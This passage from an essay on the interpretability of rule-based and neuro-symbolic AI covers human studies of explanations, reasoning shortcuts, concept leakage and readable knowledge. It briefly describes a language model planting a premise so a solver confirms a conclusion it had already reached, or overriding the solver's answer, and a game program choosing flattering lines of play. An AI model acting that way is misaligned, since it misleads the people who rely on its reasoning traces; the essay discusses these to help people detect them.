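The main comparison involved 58 online workers with middling scores at the start. All practised on nine positions and saw which moves were right. Half also saw explanations, in words and pictures, based on the program's rules. Afterwards, the people who had seen explanations did better than the others on positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028). The explanations made no difference on positions that could be won in one move. On positions that took three moves to win, people got worse after studying the explanations (p = 0.005).

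Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with a "cognitive window", which has two bounds. One is on how complex a set of rules people can learn. They assume that a learner searches among possible sets of rules, and they estimate the number of possibilities as

mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where m is the number of templates for a rule, p the number of predicates, j the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n the number of rules. For the Island Game, m is 4 and p and j are both 2, so each extra rule multiplies the number of possibilities by 32. Four rules give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion. If the number is too large for the learner, the theory predicts harm, because people pick up only some of the rules and then play badly.

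The other bound concerns the mental steps needed to apply the rules. Ai and colleagues add up the lengths of all the expressions a person would have to keep track of. For example, writing down a board takes 10 symbols, and working out a single move from it takes 34. An explanation should help only if it makes this total lower than it would be for someone working from the basic rules of the game. Counting pairs saves a lot of looking ahead when a win is two moves away, but none when it is one move away.

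The results fit the window but don't test it independently, because Ai and colleagues used participants' descriptions of their strategies in the same experiment to estimate how many rules people could learn. They put the limit at two rules for the online workers and four for a small group of students, while the strategy for winning in three moves needs seven. The experiment tested only three kinds of position, so other accounts would fit too. For instance, the longest explanation may simply have confused people. Whatever the reason, the experiment shows that a correct explanation can make people worse at the task.

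### Teaching order and explanations by language models

If people can learn only a few rules at a time, teaching the simple ones first should help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two at a time. Some learned to merge before learning to sort, and others learned to sort first. Half of each group saw explanations of merging based on rules that a program had learned.

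Among the 79 people in the analysis, those who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting. The explanations had no significant effect on how well people merged or sorted. Ai and colleagues had predicted that the explanations wouldn't improve merging, because the learned rule for merging was no simpler to apply than the basic steps. This gives some support to the cognitive window, but each group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

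The researchers also compared people's choices of which fruits to weigh with the comparisons made by standard sorting algorithms. In the groups that learned merging first, 10% of final attempts resembled merge sort among people who had seen no explanations, compared with 2.5% among those who had. People who had seen explanations more often used something like quick sort, another efficient method. Explanations can therefore change what people do without leading them to copy the method described.

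For the Island Game and for sorting, researchers wrote the templates that turned the rules into English. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, used language models instead. The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the suspects as evenly as it can, and the researchers scored each choice by the information it would provide:

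H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of suspects in the smaller group. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, and one that splits them one and seven provides about 0.54. A program learned logical rules for choosing a test, two models described the rules in English, and another model turned the descriptions into one explanation. Experts checked the best explanations for errors before anyone used them.

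Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 taught themselves, 62 saw the language models' explanations, and 42 saw short explanations by experts. Everyone then answered questions about circuits, blocked water pipes, and searching for a number in an ordered list. The type of explanation made no significant difference to their answers on any of the three topics.

Before the trial, three language models acting as judges (DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini) had rated explanations of this kind above the handwritten templates from the earlier studies, which they judged to lack context and depth. Yet at least one of those templates had helped people play the Island Game. The judges had been told to consider depth and level of detail, so their preference for longer texts is not surprising.

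The experts' short explanations may have helped some people. Among the 56 participants who did well on their first question, those given the short explanations chose better circuit tests than either of the other groups, by about one standard deviation. The researchers had not originally planned this subgroup analysis, so another trial is needed to confirm the result.

### New concepts, rule order and visible mistakes

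Some sources of length in a set of rules are harder on the reader than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules in no particular order. They asked people to predict an output, verify a suggested one, and say whether a change in the input would change the answer. Newly defined concepts slowed people down more than repeated variables did, across different tasks and subjects. If a definition such as `parent` saves only one or two repeated conditions, a reader may therefore be quicker without it.

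How the rules are arranged matters too. Muggleton and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec that compared decision sets with decision lists. People were three times as accurate at describing a class of cases when they had a decision set, and they took less time. This agrees with the mathematical results on decision lists, where the reason for an answer often lies in the rules above the one that gives it. Muggleton and colleagues also cite a study in which people answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with decision trees or written rules.

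People who can predict what a model will do may still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people could see how it calculated a price, while others saw only the inputs and the result.

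People who could see how a two-input model calculated its output were better at predicting that output. But they did not follow the model's advice more closely, and seeing the calculation made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large errors. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded participants. The model was a weighted sum, so the result may not apply to logical rules. Still, it is evidence against assuming that people who can see a faulty step will spot it, as Kaelbling spotted the fault in the rule that parents love their children.

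### Measures that need no readers

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so researchers often count rules, conditions or the levels of a tree instead. CORELS, the program that learned Rudin's four-line list, does this when it charges a fixed penalty for each rule. Such counts are easy to calculate, but they can be misleading. The program for `ancestor` is much shorter than the eight-rule version of great-grandparent, yet students found ancestor the hardest of the four relations. Its last rule uses `p` to define `p`, so a reader may have to apply it many times to answer one question. (Ancestor also came last for everyone, so tiredness may have lowered its scores.)

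Sabbatini's *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems* tries to improve on simple counts. The model accounts for the number of rules, the number of conditions in each, how hard those conditions are to interpret, how many alternatives they allow, and whether the rules are ordered. A condition such as "at least three of these five symptoms" looks like one item, but there are ten ways to choose the three symptoms. In an ordered list, a reader must also remember that no earlier rule applied. Other settings represent how well a particular reader copes with each kind of difficulty.

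This is more realistic than a count of rules, but the model doesn't account for overlaps and conflicts between rules, which Siala and colleagues found to be common. Sabbatini's experiment compared knowledge bases with different structures, using profiles to represent different users. Researchers would still have to test real people to find out whether the scores predict how long they take or how many mistakes they make.

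A more ambitious approach is to define simulatability exactly. Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, call the required property inference equivariance. Suppose a translation turns the model's inputs and outputs into terms that the reader understands. The property holds if

translation(model(x)) = reader(translation(x)) for every input x.

In other words, the reader gets the same answer by reasoning from the translated input as by translating the model's output. The example of Tom's smile has two yes-or-no inputs, so there are only four cases to check. Ten inputs give 1,024 cases, which would take a person almost three hours at ten seconds each. At the same pace, thirty inputs would take about 340 years.

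Barbiero and colleagues propose to avoid this exponential growth by checking a model one step at a time. In the hall light example, each of the nine definitions combines two values, so a reader has to check only four cases for each, or 36 in total. This works if the reader understands what every intermediate symbol stands for. If they misunderstand p5, the error carries through to the final answer even if they handle all the other definitions correctly.

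Another common measure is the correctness of an explanation, or how accurately it reflects what the model does. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more correct explanations improve understanding. The researchers showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A coloured band showed people where to look. In some groups, the researchers shifted the band so it covered only part of the right stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people predicted the AI's answers for 20 new ones.

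| Share of the band in the right place | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would get 50% of the predictions right. People predicted significantly worse when the explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with a perfectly placed band, many people did little better than guessing. Twenty-three of the 51 predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern the AI used. People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with the least correct explanations, whose predictions were barely better than guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

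The coloured bands showed people where to look but not what to look for. A logical rule specifies both, so people might do better with rules. But the experiment is a reason to be cautious about rules that researchers extract from a neural network, because a high score for matching the network doesn't show that people can use the rules.

### Language models in place of readers

Researchers can also run such an experiment with a language model in place of people. In this method, called automated simulatability, the language model reads an explanation of another model and tries to predict that model's answers. More accurate predictions are supposed to mean a better explanation. However, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, report that language models can often predict the answers well without using the explanation.

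One task was to predict which profession a classifier would assign to the subject of a short biography. A language model could often do this by naming the person's true profession, since the biography usually reveals it and the classifier is usually right. The researchers therefore chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, which meant a language model that always named the true profession would score 50%.

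Even so, language models scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. To reach 70%, a language model must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The same cases are probably hard for both. Adding explanations improved the scores only slightly and did not help one of the four language models.

The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference either. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another showed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods averaged 71.2%. Explanations helped more on difficult tasks, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance.

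An earlier remedy was to replace the class names with labels such as Class_0, so that a language model would have to learn what each label meant from the explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different shortcut. They invented an explanation that only matched each label to its name, for instance Class_0 to "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier makes its decisions, but it outscored every real method.

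The same problem would arise with Tom's family. A person or a language model can answer "yes" without reading any of the rules when asked whether a father smiles when he sees his daughter. Muggleton and colleagues invented their chemicals, and Baer and colleagues used meaningless curves, to stop people from answering this way. Poché and colleagues likewise recommend unfamiliar or difficult tasks, along with more test cases in which the classifier is wrong.

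The language models that stood in for readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so they were much weaker than the best models of 2026. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also know more about the task beforehand, which could make the shortcut even more effective.

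## When a neural network supplies the symbols

If the camera in Tom's kitchen mistakes a neighbour's child for Mia, the trace can reach a false conclusion even though every step is valid. Every system that combines a neural network with logic has some version of this risk, but where the error can enter depends on what the network does.

| The network's job | What a person can read | What a person cannot read |
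|---|---|---|
| Turn images or other raw input into named facts | the facts, the rules and the derivation | why the network produced those facts |
| Translate ordinary language into formulas for a solver, a program that works out what they imply | the original text, the formulas and the derivation | why the network chose those formulas |
| Choose the steps of a search or a proof | the steps, and any checks on them | why the network preferred those steps |

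### Right sums from wrong digits

Besides making occasional errors, a network can learn to misread its input in a way that never affects the system's answers during training. This can happen because engineers often train the whole system on final answers alone, since having people label every fact in every image is expensive.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, studied systems that look at pictures of two handwritten digits and have to give their sum. The rule for addition is fixed, but nobody tells the network which digit a picture shows. In one version, the even digits appear only in the pairs (0, 6), (2, 8), (4, 6) and (4, 8). Here is one thing the network could learn:

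| Digits in the pictures | Correct sum | Digits the network reports | Resulting sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 6 | 1 and 5 | 6 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 3 and 7 | 10 |
| 4 and 6 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| 4 and 8 | 12 | 5 and 7 | 12 |

Every sum is right even though every digit is wrong. A trace for the third pair would start from `digit(left, 5)` and `digit(right, 5)` and conclude that the sum is 10, and a checker would accept it. In what researchers call a reasoning shortcut, the system gives correct answers that obey its rules, but its symbols do not mean what their names suggest.

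A little algebra shows where the shortcut comes from. Suppose the network reads 4 as 4 + s. To get the last two sums right, it must read 6 as 6 − s and 8 as 8 − s. The first two sums then force it to read 0 as s and 2 as 2 + s. Each training pair has one digit from {0, 2, 4} and one from {6, 8}, so the errors always cancel. The network can only report digits from 0 to 9, so s can be anything from 0 to 5. That leaves the correct reading and five shortcuts. (Marconato and colleagues count seven solutions, but only these six satisfy all four sums.)

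Nothing in the training favours s = 0. With s = 1, the system fails on a new pair such as 0 and 2, giving 1 + 3 = 4. It still gets 2 and 6 right, so even a test on new pairs could miss the fault.

The same thing can happen in a car. Suppose the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and the network reports a red light whenever it detects either. The car stops when it should, but after stopping for a pedestrian it gives a red light as the reason. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving this network to an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on towards the pedestrian. A formal proof that it always stops for pedestrians would not help, because the proof would only cover cases where the network reports the symbol `pedestrian`, and here it reports a red light instead.

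### When shortcuts arise and how common they are

Let g be the true facts in a training case, β(g) the answer that the rules give for them, and α(g) the facts that the network reports. The system gets all its training answers right if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The intended solution is α(g) = g, and any other α that meets the condition is a shortcut. Shortcuts are possible when different facts lead to the same answer and the network is flexible enough to predict one in place of another. According to Marconato and colleagues, the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations of facts in the training data, the training objective and the network's design.

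More data does not always reveal that a network has learned the wrong symbols. A network could look at the ten switches controlling the hall light and report every "up" as "down" and vice versa. If k switches are up, it reports that 10 − k are up, which is odd exactly when k is odd. Because the light depends only on whether the number of "up" switches is odd or even, the system predicts the light correctly for all 1,024 combinations, and no further example could expose the mistake.

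The number of shortcuts can be enormous. If M combinations of facts lead to the same answer, a sufficiently flexible network can map them onto one another in Mᴹ ways without changing that answer. For the parity of three inputs, each answer has four combinations, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions, and only one is correct. For a driving task with 21 concepts, Marconato and colleagues' formula gives a number with more than 900 digits.

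Checking that a task has no shortcuts is also hard in general. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that the problem is co-NP-complete. Shortcuts can be missed by a natural quick test, which checks whether any two values can be swapped without changing the answers. The paper gives an example where no such swap exists but shortcuts remain, because three or more values can be rotated in a cycle.

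These counts show what a network could learn. Marconato and colleagues tested what networks learn in practice by training three systems, DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, until they had 30 copies of each that performed nearly perfectly. Although the training data for addition contained all 100 pairs of digits, 97% of the DeepProbLog copies, 83% of the Semantic Loss copies and all the Logic Tensor Networks copies had learned shortcuts.

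When the researchers made each system process the two pictures separately with the same network, the share fell to zero. This happened because two pictures of the same digit c must add up to 2c, so the network has to read each as c.

This remedy failed when the training data left out most pairs, as in the example with even digits. The researchers used eight ordered pairs of even digits and eight of odd digits. They measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 here and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The three systems scored between 85 and 99 for the sums and below 1 for the digits.

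Results on real driving images were less extreme. DeepProbLog chose among actions such as stopping and turning left, using concepts such as "road clear". It scored 71 on actions and 39 on concepts.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review later work and find shortcuts in many benchmarks, but say it is hard to gauge how common these are in real applications. They add that a shortcut does no harm if people only want accurate answers in familiar conditions. This is a fair defence of such systems as predictors, but not of their traces, which are the reason for calling them interpretable.

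### Remedies for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to train the network on labels for some of the pictures. In the example with even digits, one label is enough in principle, because if the network must classify a picture of 4 as 4, then s is 0 and the other digits follow.

Training does not always find the one solution that the algebra allows. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues supplied labels for 4 and 9, which should have determined both the even and the odd digits, but DeepProbLog's digit score stayed at 0.1. It rose to 88 when they also encouraged the network to use all ten digits about equally often, and to 96 when the system also had to reconstruct the pictures from its internal description. No combination of these methods raised Semantic Loss's score above 62.

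A second task can also expose wrong digits. In the example, the six possible readings of (0, 6) are (0, 6), (1, 5), (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 1), and only the first has a product of 0. In an experiment with three other pairs, systems that learned only sums scored about 0 on the digits, those that learned only products scored between 38 and 78, and those that learned both scored at least 98. Finding a second task that works is difficult. In one of the review's examples, a system that also had to determine whether the first digit was larger could still use a shortcut.

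Labels are less effective on real driving images, where they raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39 to 61 but lowered its action score from 71 to 68. The review lists ten remedies. Researchers had tested four of them on this driving data, and none prevented all shortcuts.

Later methods try to reduce the amount of labelling needed. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses a few labelled examples of each concept, called prototypes, and the network classifies a new input by its similarity to them. This works best if examples of a concept form a distinct cluster in the network's internal representation. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, combine rules and constraints in one matrix and find that how the logic connects to the network strongly affects shortcuts.

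When shortcuts remain, a system can at least warn people about them, though an ordinary system tends to be very confident even in badly grounded symbols. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, and encourages them to find different solutions. One might read a 4 as a 5 while another reads it as a 7. Their disagreement shows that nobody should trust that symbol, while they will agree on symbols that the training data determines. People can then label the doubtful cases first. This seems to me the most useful remedy for someone reading a trace, because it identifies which facts to question.

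### What a concept's value can hide

In a concept bottleneck model, a network predicts a set of named concepts, and a simpler component uses only those concepts to choose an answer. People usually supply the concept labels used in training, which gives direct evidence that the names fit. But a concept's value is often a number between 0 and 1, and this number can carry information that the name does not cover, a problem researchers call leakage.

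Here is an invented model with one concept, `red_light`. It stops the car if the value is above 0.3.

| Scene | Value of `red_light` | Rounded to yes or no | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| red light | 0.9 | yes | stop |
| pedestrian, no red light | 0.4 | no | stop |
| empty road, no red light | 0.1 | no | go |

The concept is correct in all three scenes after rounding, so an ordinary test of concept accuracy would find no errors. Yet the second component can use the difference between 0.4 and 0.1 to determine whether there is a pedestrian. Training can produce this because the extra information improves the final answers.

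One way to measure leakage is to replace each value with 1 for yes or 0 for no and see how much worse the answers become. Here, 0.4 becomes 0, the car no longer stops for the pedestrian, and the model gets two scenes right instead of three.

Another way is to measure the extra information directly:

leakage = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, V)

Y is the correct action, C is whether there really is a red light, and V is the value of `red_light`. H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose the three scenes are equally common. If there is no red light, stopping and going are equally likely to be correct, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Two thirds of the scenes have no red light, so H(Y | C) is 2/3. Knowing V removes all uncertainty, so the leakage is 2/3 of a bit. The leakage would be 0 if V didn't help predict the correct action once C was known.

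People can also test for leakage by correcting a concept. If someone sees a red-light value of 0.4 for a scene with no red light and changes it to 0, the new value is accurate, but the car now drives towards the pedestrian. Leakage therefore undermines one of the main advantages of explicit knowledge, which is that people can edit it and predict the effect.

Extracting a logical formula can hide the problem. In *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues train a network to rely on a few concepts and then derive formulas from its behaviour. The network calculates with the exact values, while the formulas count a concept as true if its value is at least 0.5. The formulas therefore treat the pairs of values (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) as the same, although the network might not. They suggest splitting a concept into finer ones when this happens. In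 the driving example, the obvious repair is to add the concept `pedestrian`.

Forcing every concept to be exactly 0 or 1 would also help prevent leakage. The network could then pass on extra information only by getting a concept wrong, which a test of concept accuracy can detect. However, the answers may be worse when the list of concepts is incomplete.

A model can learn the correct concepts and still learn the wrong rule. For example, a model might have to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, but its training data never includes an even digit followed by an odd one. If 1 stands for odd and 0 for even, subtracting the second value from the first gives the right answer for every training pair. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1 instead of 1. In the 2025 review, Marconato and colleagues use the term "joint reasoning shortcuts" for cases where a model learns wrong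 concepts, wrong rules or both and still gives correct answers. These can vastly outnumber the shortcuts that arise when the rules are fixed, and many of the remedies for fixed-rule shortcuts do not work for them.

### Language models that write logic

A language model can translate a problem into formulas and leave the reasoning to a solver. Suppose the problem is: "Nobody may enter without a badge. Ana has a badge. May Ana enter?" Here are two possible translations of the first sentence:

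```
may_enter(x) → has_badge(x)
has_badge(x) → may_enter(x)
```

The first formula is correct, and the answer is "unknown", because Ana might need something else as well. The second reverses the arrow, so the solver answers "yes". The solver's derivation is valid in both cases. Software can force a language model to write only well-formed formulas, as Chiatti and colleagues mention, but that would not prevent this error, because both formulas are well formed.

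Such mistakes were still common in 2026. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test on real software requirements, even the best model got about one in six first attempts wrong. That rate is for the models tested and for translation into temporal logic, so it does not transfer directly to newer models or simpler puzzles. The Lean code for some of OpenAI's October papers also leaves out the main theorem, but this is not necessarily an error, since formalising a lesser result can be useful.

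A language model may also have to invent its own predicates. The 2025 review describes work by Stein and colleagues, who asked models to produce both the concepts and a program for solving a task. The programs reached high accuracy even though some of the symbols were poorly grounded, which Stein and colleagues call "symbol hallucinations". These resemble reasoning shortcuts, except that no fixed set of rules creates the ambiguity.

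The solver's derivation may not show how the whole system reasoned, because the language model can affect the answer before and after the solver runs. If the system always returns the solver's answer, the derivation accurately records how the system got from the formulas to that answer, but not how the model arrived at the formulas. A model that had already reached the answer "yes" could write `may_enter(Ana)` as a premise, and the solver would confirm it in one step. If the system doesn't always return the solver's answer, the model could also receive "unknown" from the solver and output "yes" anyway.

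People can catch a planted conclusion by trying to match every premise to a sentence in the original text. They can test whether the solver matters by changing its answer and seeing whether the system's final answer changes too. Chiatti and colleagues warn that language models are often unreliable both at choosing a tool and at using its output, and that an early mistake can spread through a long series of steps.

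The text a model writes for people may also follow a different argument from its formal output, as with the written and Lean proofs of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result.

### AlphaGo and AlphaProof

AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. It combined a search through possible moves with neural networks that suggested promising moves and estimated who would win from a given position. Here is a much simplified search with invented estimates of AlphaGo's chance of winning:

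| AlphaGo's move | Opponent's reply | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | first reply | 62% |
| A | second reply | 55% |
| B | first reply | 70% |
| B | second reply | 40% |

If the opponent chooses the better reply each time, A leads to 55% and B to 40%, so the program plays A. (The real program explored far more positions and combined its estimates in a more complicated way.) Anyone who knows Go can read these lines of play, confirm that the moves are legal and see why the program chose A, but they can't see why the network estimated 55%. If the true figure were 35%, B would be the better move, and the table wouldn't show it.

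Showing people more lines of play would not necessarily help. A program could pick a few in which A turns out well, and a beginner might find them convincing. The game could go that way, but the program would have chosen those lines to agree with a judgement it had made in another way.

AlphaProof, also by Google DeepMind, searches for proofs in Lean. A network proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or works out what remains to be proved. Suppose the task is to prove that the square of an even number is even:

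| Proposed step | Lean's response |
|---|---|
| write the number as 2k | accepted; show that (2k)² is twice a whole number |
| use k² as that whole number | rejected, because 2k² is not always equal to 4k² |
| use 2k² instead | accepted; proof complete |

The finished proof contains the first and third steps but does not explain why the network proposed 2k². For a hard theorem, a choice like this may be the most interesting part. Chiatti and colleagues note that users can give AlphaProof new lemmas (intermediate results) or AlphaGo new rules, but neither system can explain its own choices.

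Despite this similarity, the unreadable network matters much less in AlphaProof than in AlphaGo. AlphaGo cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so its choice of move still depends on the network's estimates when the search ends. A finished Lean proof does not depend on estimates, so the theorem would be just as certain if the network had proposed the steps through faulty reasoning or at random.

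This protection covers only the formal statement and only successful searches. When AlphaProof attempted problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated them into Lean by hand, so any mistranslation would have been a human error. If AlphaProof finds no proof, the theorem may be false, or the network may have missed an available step. The user then has no checked result and no readable account of why the search went where it did.

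## Whether a system with broad knowledge could stay readable

AlphaProof's formulas cover mathematics, and Rudin's list covers one prediction about arrests. A system that could answer everyday questions would also need to know that tyres are usually black and that balloons burst. Critics of neural networks often suggest that such a system would be readable if engineers built it from something other than matrices, the grids of numbers inside a network. The main reply is that the difficulty comes from the world's complexity, so anything that captured as much of the world as a large language model does would be about as hard to read.

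### Complexity that comes from the world

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) compare tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a similarly short way to judge a position in Go. Books of advice help, but no matter how much advice a player learns, more would still improve their play.

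Lillicrap and Kording think everyday knowledge is more like Go. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. None of these facts follows from the others, so no formula can replace a list of them. They cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 kinds of object.

The length of the list would depend on how much people know about each kind. At one page each, a person could read it in seven or eight months of full-time work. At a megabyte of text each, which Lillicrap and Kording consider possible, it would take about 200 years. A thousand people could divide the longer list and read it in a few months, but each would know only the part they had read.

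1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, applies the argument to language models. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. 1a3orn thinks that obviously no other kind of model that learned from all human text and matched GPT-4's perplexity would be simpler. People write about everything, so a model that predicts their writing well has to represent all of it.

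1a3orn adds that matrices may be the most readable of the systems known to work. Researchers can copy a network exactly and run it one step at a time. In a brain, cells activate at irregular moments, and measuring the strength of a single connection can be a major project.

The argument makes a convincing case that a system with a great deal of knowledge can't be small, as the counting argument about short formulas also suggests. The argument is less convincing about how hard each piece is to read. An encyclopaedia and an encrypted copy of it contain the same information at about the same length, but people can read only the original.

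### Facts that people write and facts that a system learns

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, turned the argument into a dilemma in a comment on Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). If a fact such as "tires are usually black" is in the system's source code, people have to write down every such fact, which Byrnes considers unrealistic, and the code becomes too complicated to understand anyway. Cyc is the longest attempt to do this. If the fact isn't in the code, the code must define a learning algorithm that discovers it. That algorithm may be short and clear, but the algorithm that produced GPT-3 was too, and critics of neural networks still call GPT-3 inscrutable.

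Being able to read a learning algorithm is therefore different from being able to read what it learns. Lillicrap and Kording point out that programmers can use under 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. Programmers understand this code and teach it to students. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain in comparable terms how these distinguish a cat from a dog.

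Learned content is not always unreadable, though. Consider a program that counts how often each colour appears with each object and answers with the commonest:

| Object | black | red | white |
|---|---|---|---|
| tyre | 9,412 | 37 | 208 |
| fire engine | 15 | 3,960 | 122 |

Nobody wrote these invented numbers into the program, and anyone can read them. NARS likewise stored the rule it learned about grabbing food in the same notation as the facts people had given it. Byrnes's dilemma allows for systems like these. He accepts that a learning process could be more legible, but he doubts whether the content would remain legible once it covered the whole world.

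Wyeth argues that a short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it would learn and rewrite itself until "eventually it looks like noise". One reason comes from information theory: a file compressed as far as possible looks random, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a kind of compression, a mind full of knowledge might look random too.

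Wyeth calls this intuitive speculation, and it overlooks that a system doesn't have to compress its knowledge as far as possible. Redundancy makes English text longer but easier to read, and engineers might likewise accept a larger system in exchange for a clearer one. Wyeth's conclusion about safety is more modest and easier to accept: if an elegant program rewrites itself into something nobody can read, it isn't clear what anyone gained from its elegance.

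### What Legg's theorem shows

Wyeth also cites a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), a predictor is a program that reads the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next one. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The theorem is:

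if p learns every sequence ω with K(ω) ≤ n, then K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. In other words, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex.

The proof constructs a sequence that defeats the predictor by always doing the opposite of what it guesses. Suppose the predictor guesses 0 at the start and then repeats the last bit it saw:

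```
guess:     0  1  0  1  0  1  ...
sequence:  1  0  1  0  1  0  ...
```

Each term of the sequence is the reverse of the predictor's guess, so every guess is wrong. A program can generate the sequence with a copy of the predictor and a few lines that reverse its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. But the predictor never learns this sequence, so if it can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must be more complex than n. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least nearly n.

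Legg shows that a simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a billion random bits followed by 0s forever. The theorem would apply fully to the real world only if a system had to cope with every possible pattern up to some complexity, including those designed to defeat it.

The theorem is also about length, which is different from difficulty. Legg describes a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n and is only slightly longer than n bits. It runs all programs of up to n bits at once, finds one whose output matches the sequence so far, and guesses that program's next bit. Because some programs get stuck, the predictor also needs to store how many of them produce output forever. When n is 1,000, that count can have about 300 digits.

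Nearly all the predictor's complexity is in that number. A person can understand exactly what the number means and how the predictor uses it, even though its digits look random and no general method can calculate it. So the theorem rules out a short program that can learn everything, but a long one may still be easy to explain. This predictor would, however, be far too slow to be practical.

Strictly, the theorem applies to a predictor that hasn't yet seen any data, so it limits the learning algorithm rather than what the algorithm learns. Wyeth applies it to trained language models because they keep learning from the text in a prompt. This is reasonable, but it still shows only that such a model must be long.

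### Modules, restrictions and smaller models

People understand some very large programs, such as the Unity game engine, even if no one person understands the whole. They can do this because programmers divide such a program into modules that interact only in limited, documented ways. Someone who repairs the lighting needs to know what the physics module sends it, but not how that module works.

Dividing a system into modules reduces the number of interactions to consider. As a rough illustration, if any of 100 parts can affect any other, there are 4,950 pairs to consider. If the same parts form ten modules of ten, and each module interacts with the others only as a whole, there are 495 pairs, of which 450 are pairs of parts within modules and 45 are pairs of modules.

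However, a game engine has an easier subject than common sense. It can use a few laws of mechanics to calculate how a ball bounces, but a designer has to choose the colour of each tyre. Facts about balloons concern materials, parties and songs, so they don't fit neatly into one module. Programmers also designed Unity's modules for other programmers to use. The 17 million lines of Lean in the Riemann proof are also divided into modules, but mathematicians still could not explain the proof.

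Another reply is that engineers can restrict how they build a system so that it is easier to verify. A common rule in computer security is to limit the methods of construction from the start instead of building something freely and trying to secure it afterwards. Even a tiny program can be hard to analyse without such limits:

```
while n ≠ 1:
    if n is even:  n = n / 2
    otherwise:     n = 3n + 1
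```

Starting from 6, the program goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before it stops at 1. Mathematicians have spent decades trying to prove that it stops for every starting number. A programming language that allows only loops with a fixed number of repetitions can't express this program, but every program written in that language is certain to stop.

This guarantee holds even for programs that nobody has read, so a restriction can make a system easier to verify without making it more readable. A guarantee also has to cover the right property. A standard language model already satisfies this guarantee because it performs a fixed number of steps for each word. A restriction that prevented the model from deceiving anyone would be far more useful, but nobody knows how to write one.

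Some people would accept an unreadable store of knowledge as long as the system's goals were readable, which would leave much less to read. But a goal such as keeping pedestrians safe still depends on the system's symbol for a pedestrian, and a neural network may have learned the wrong meaning for that symbol.

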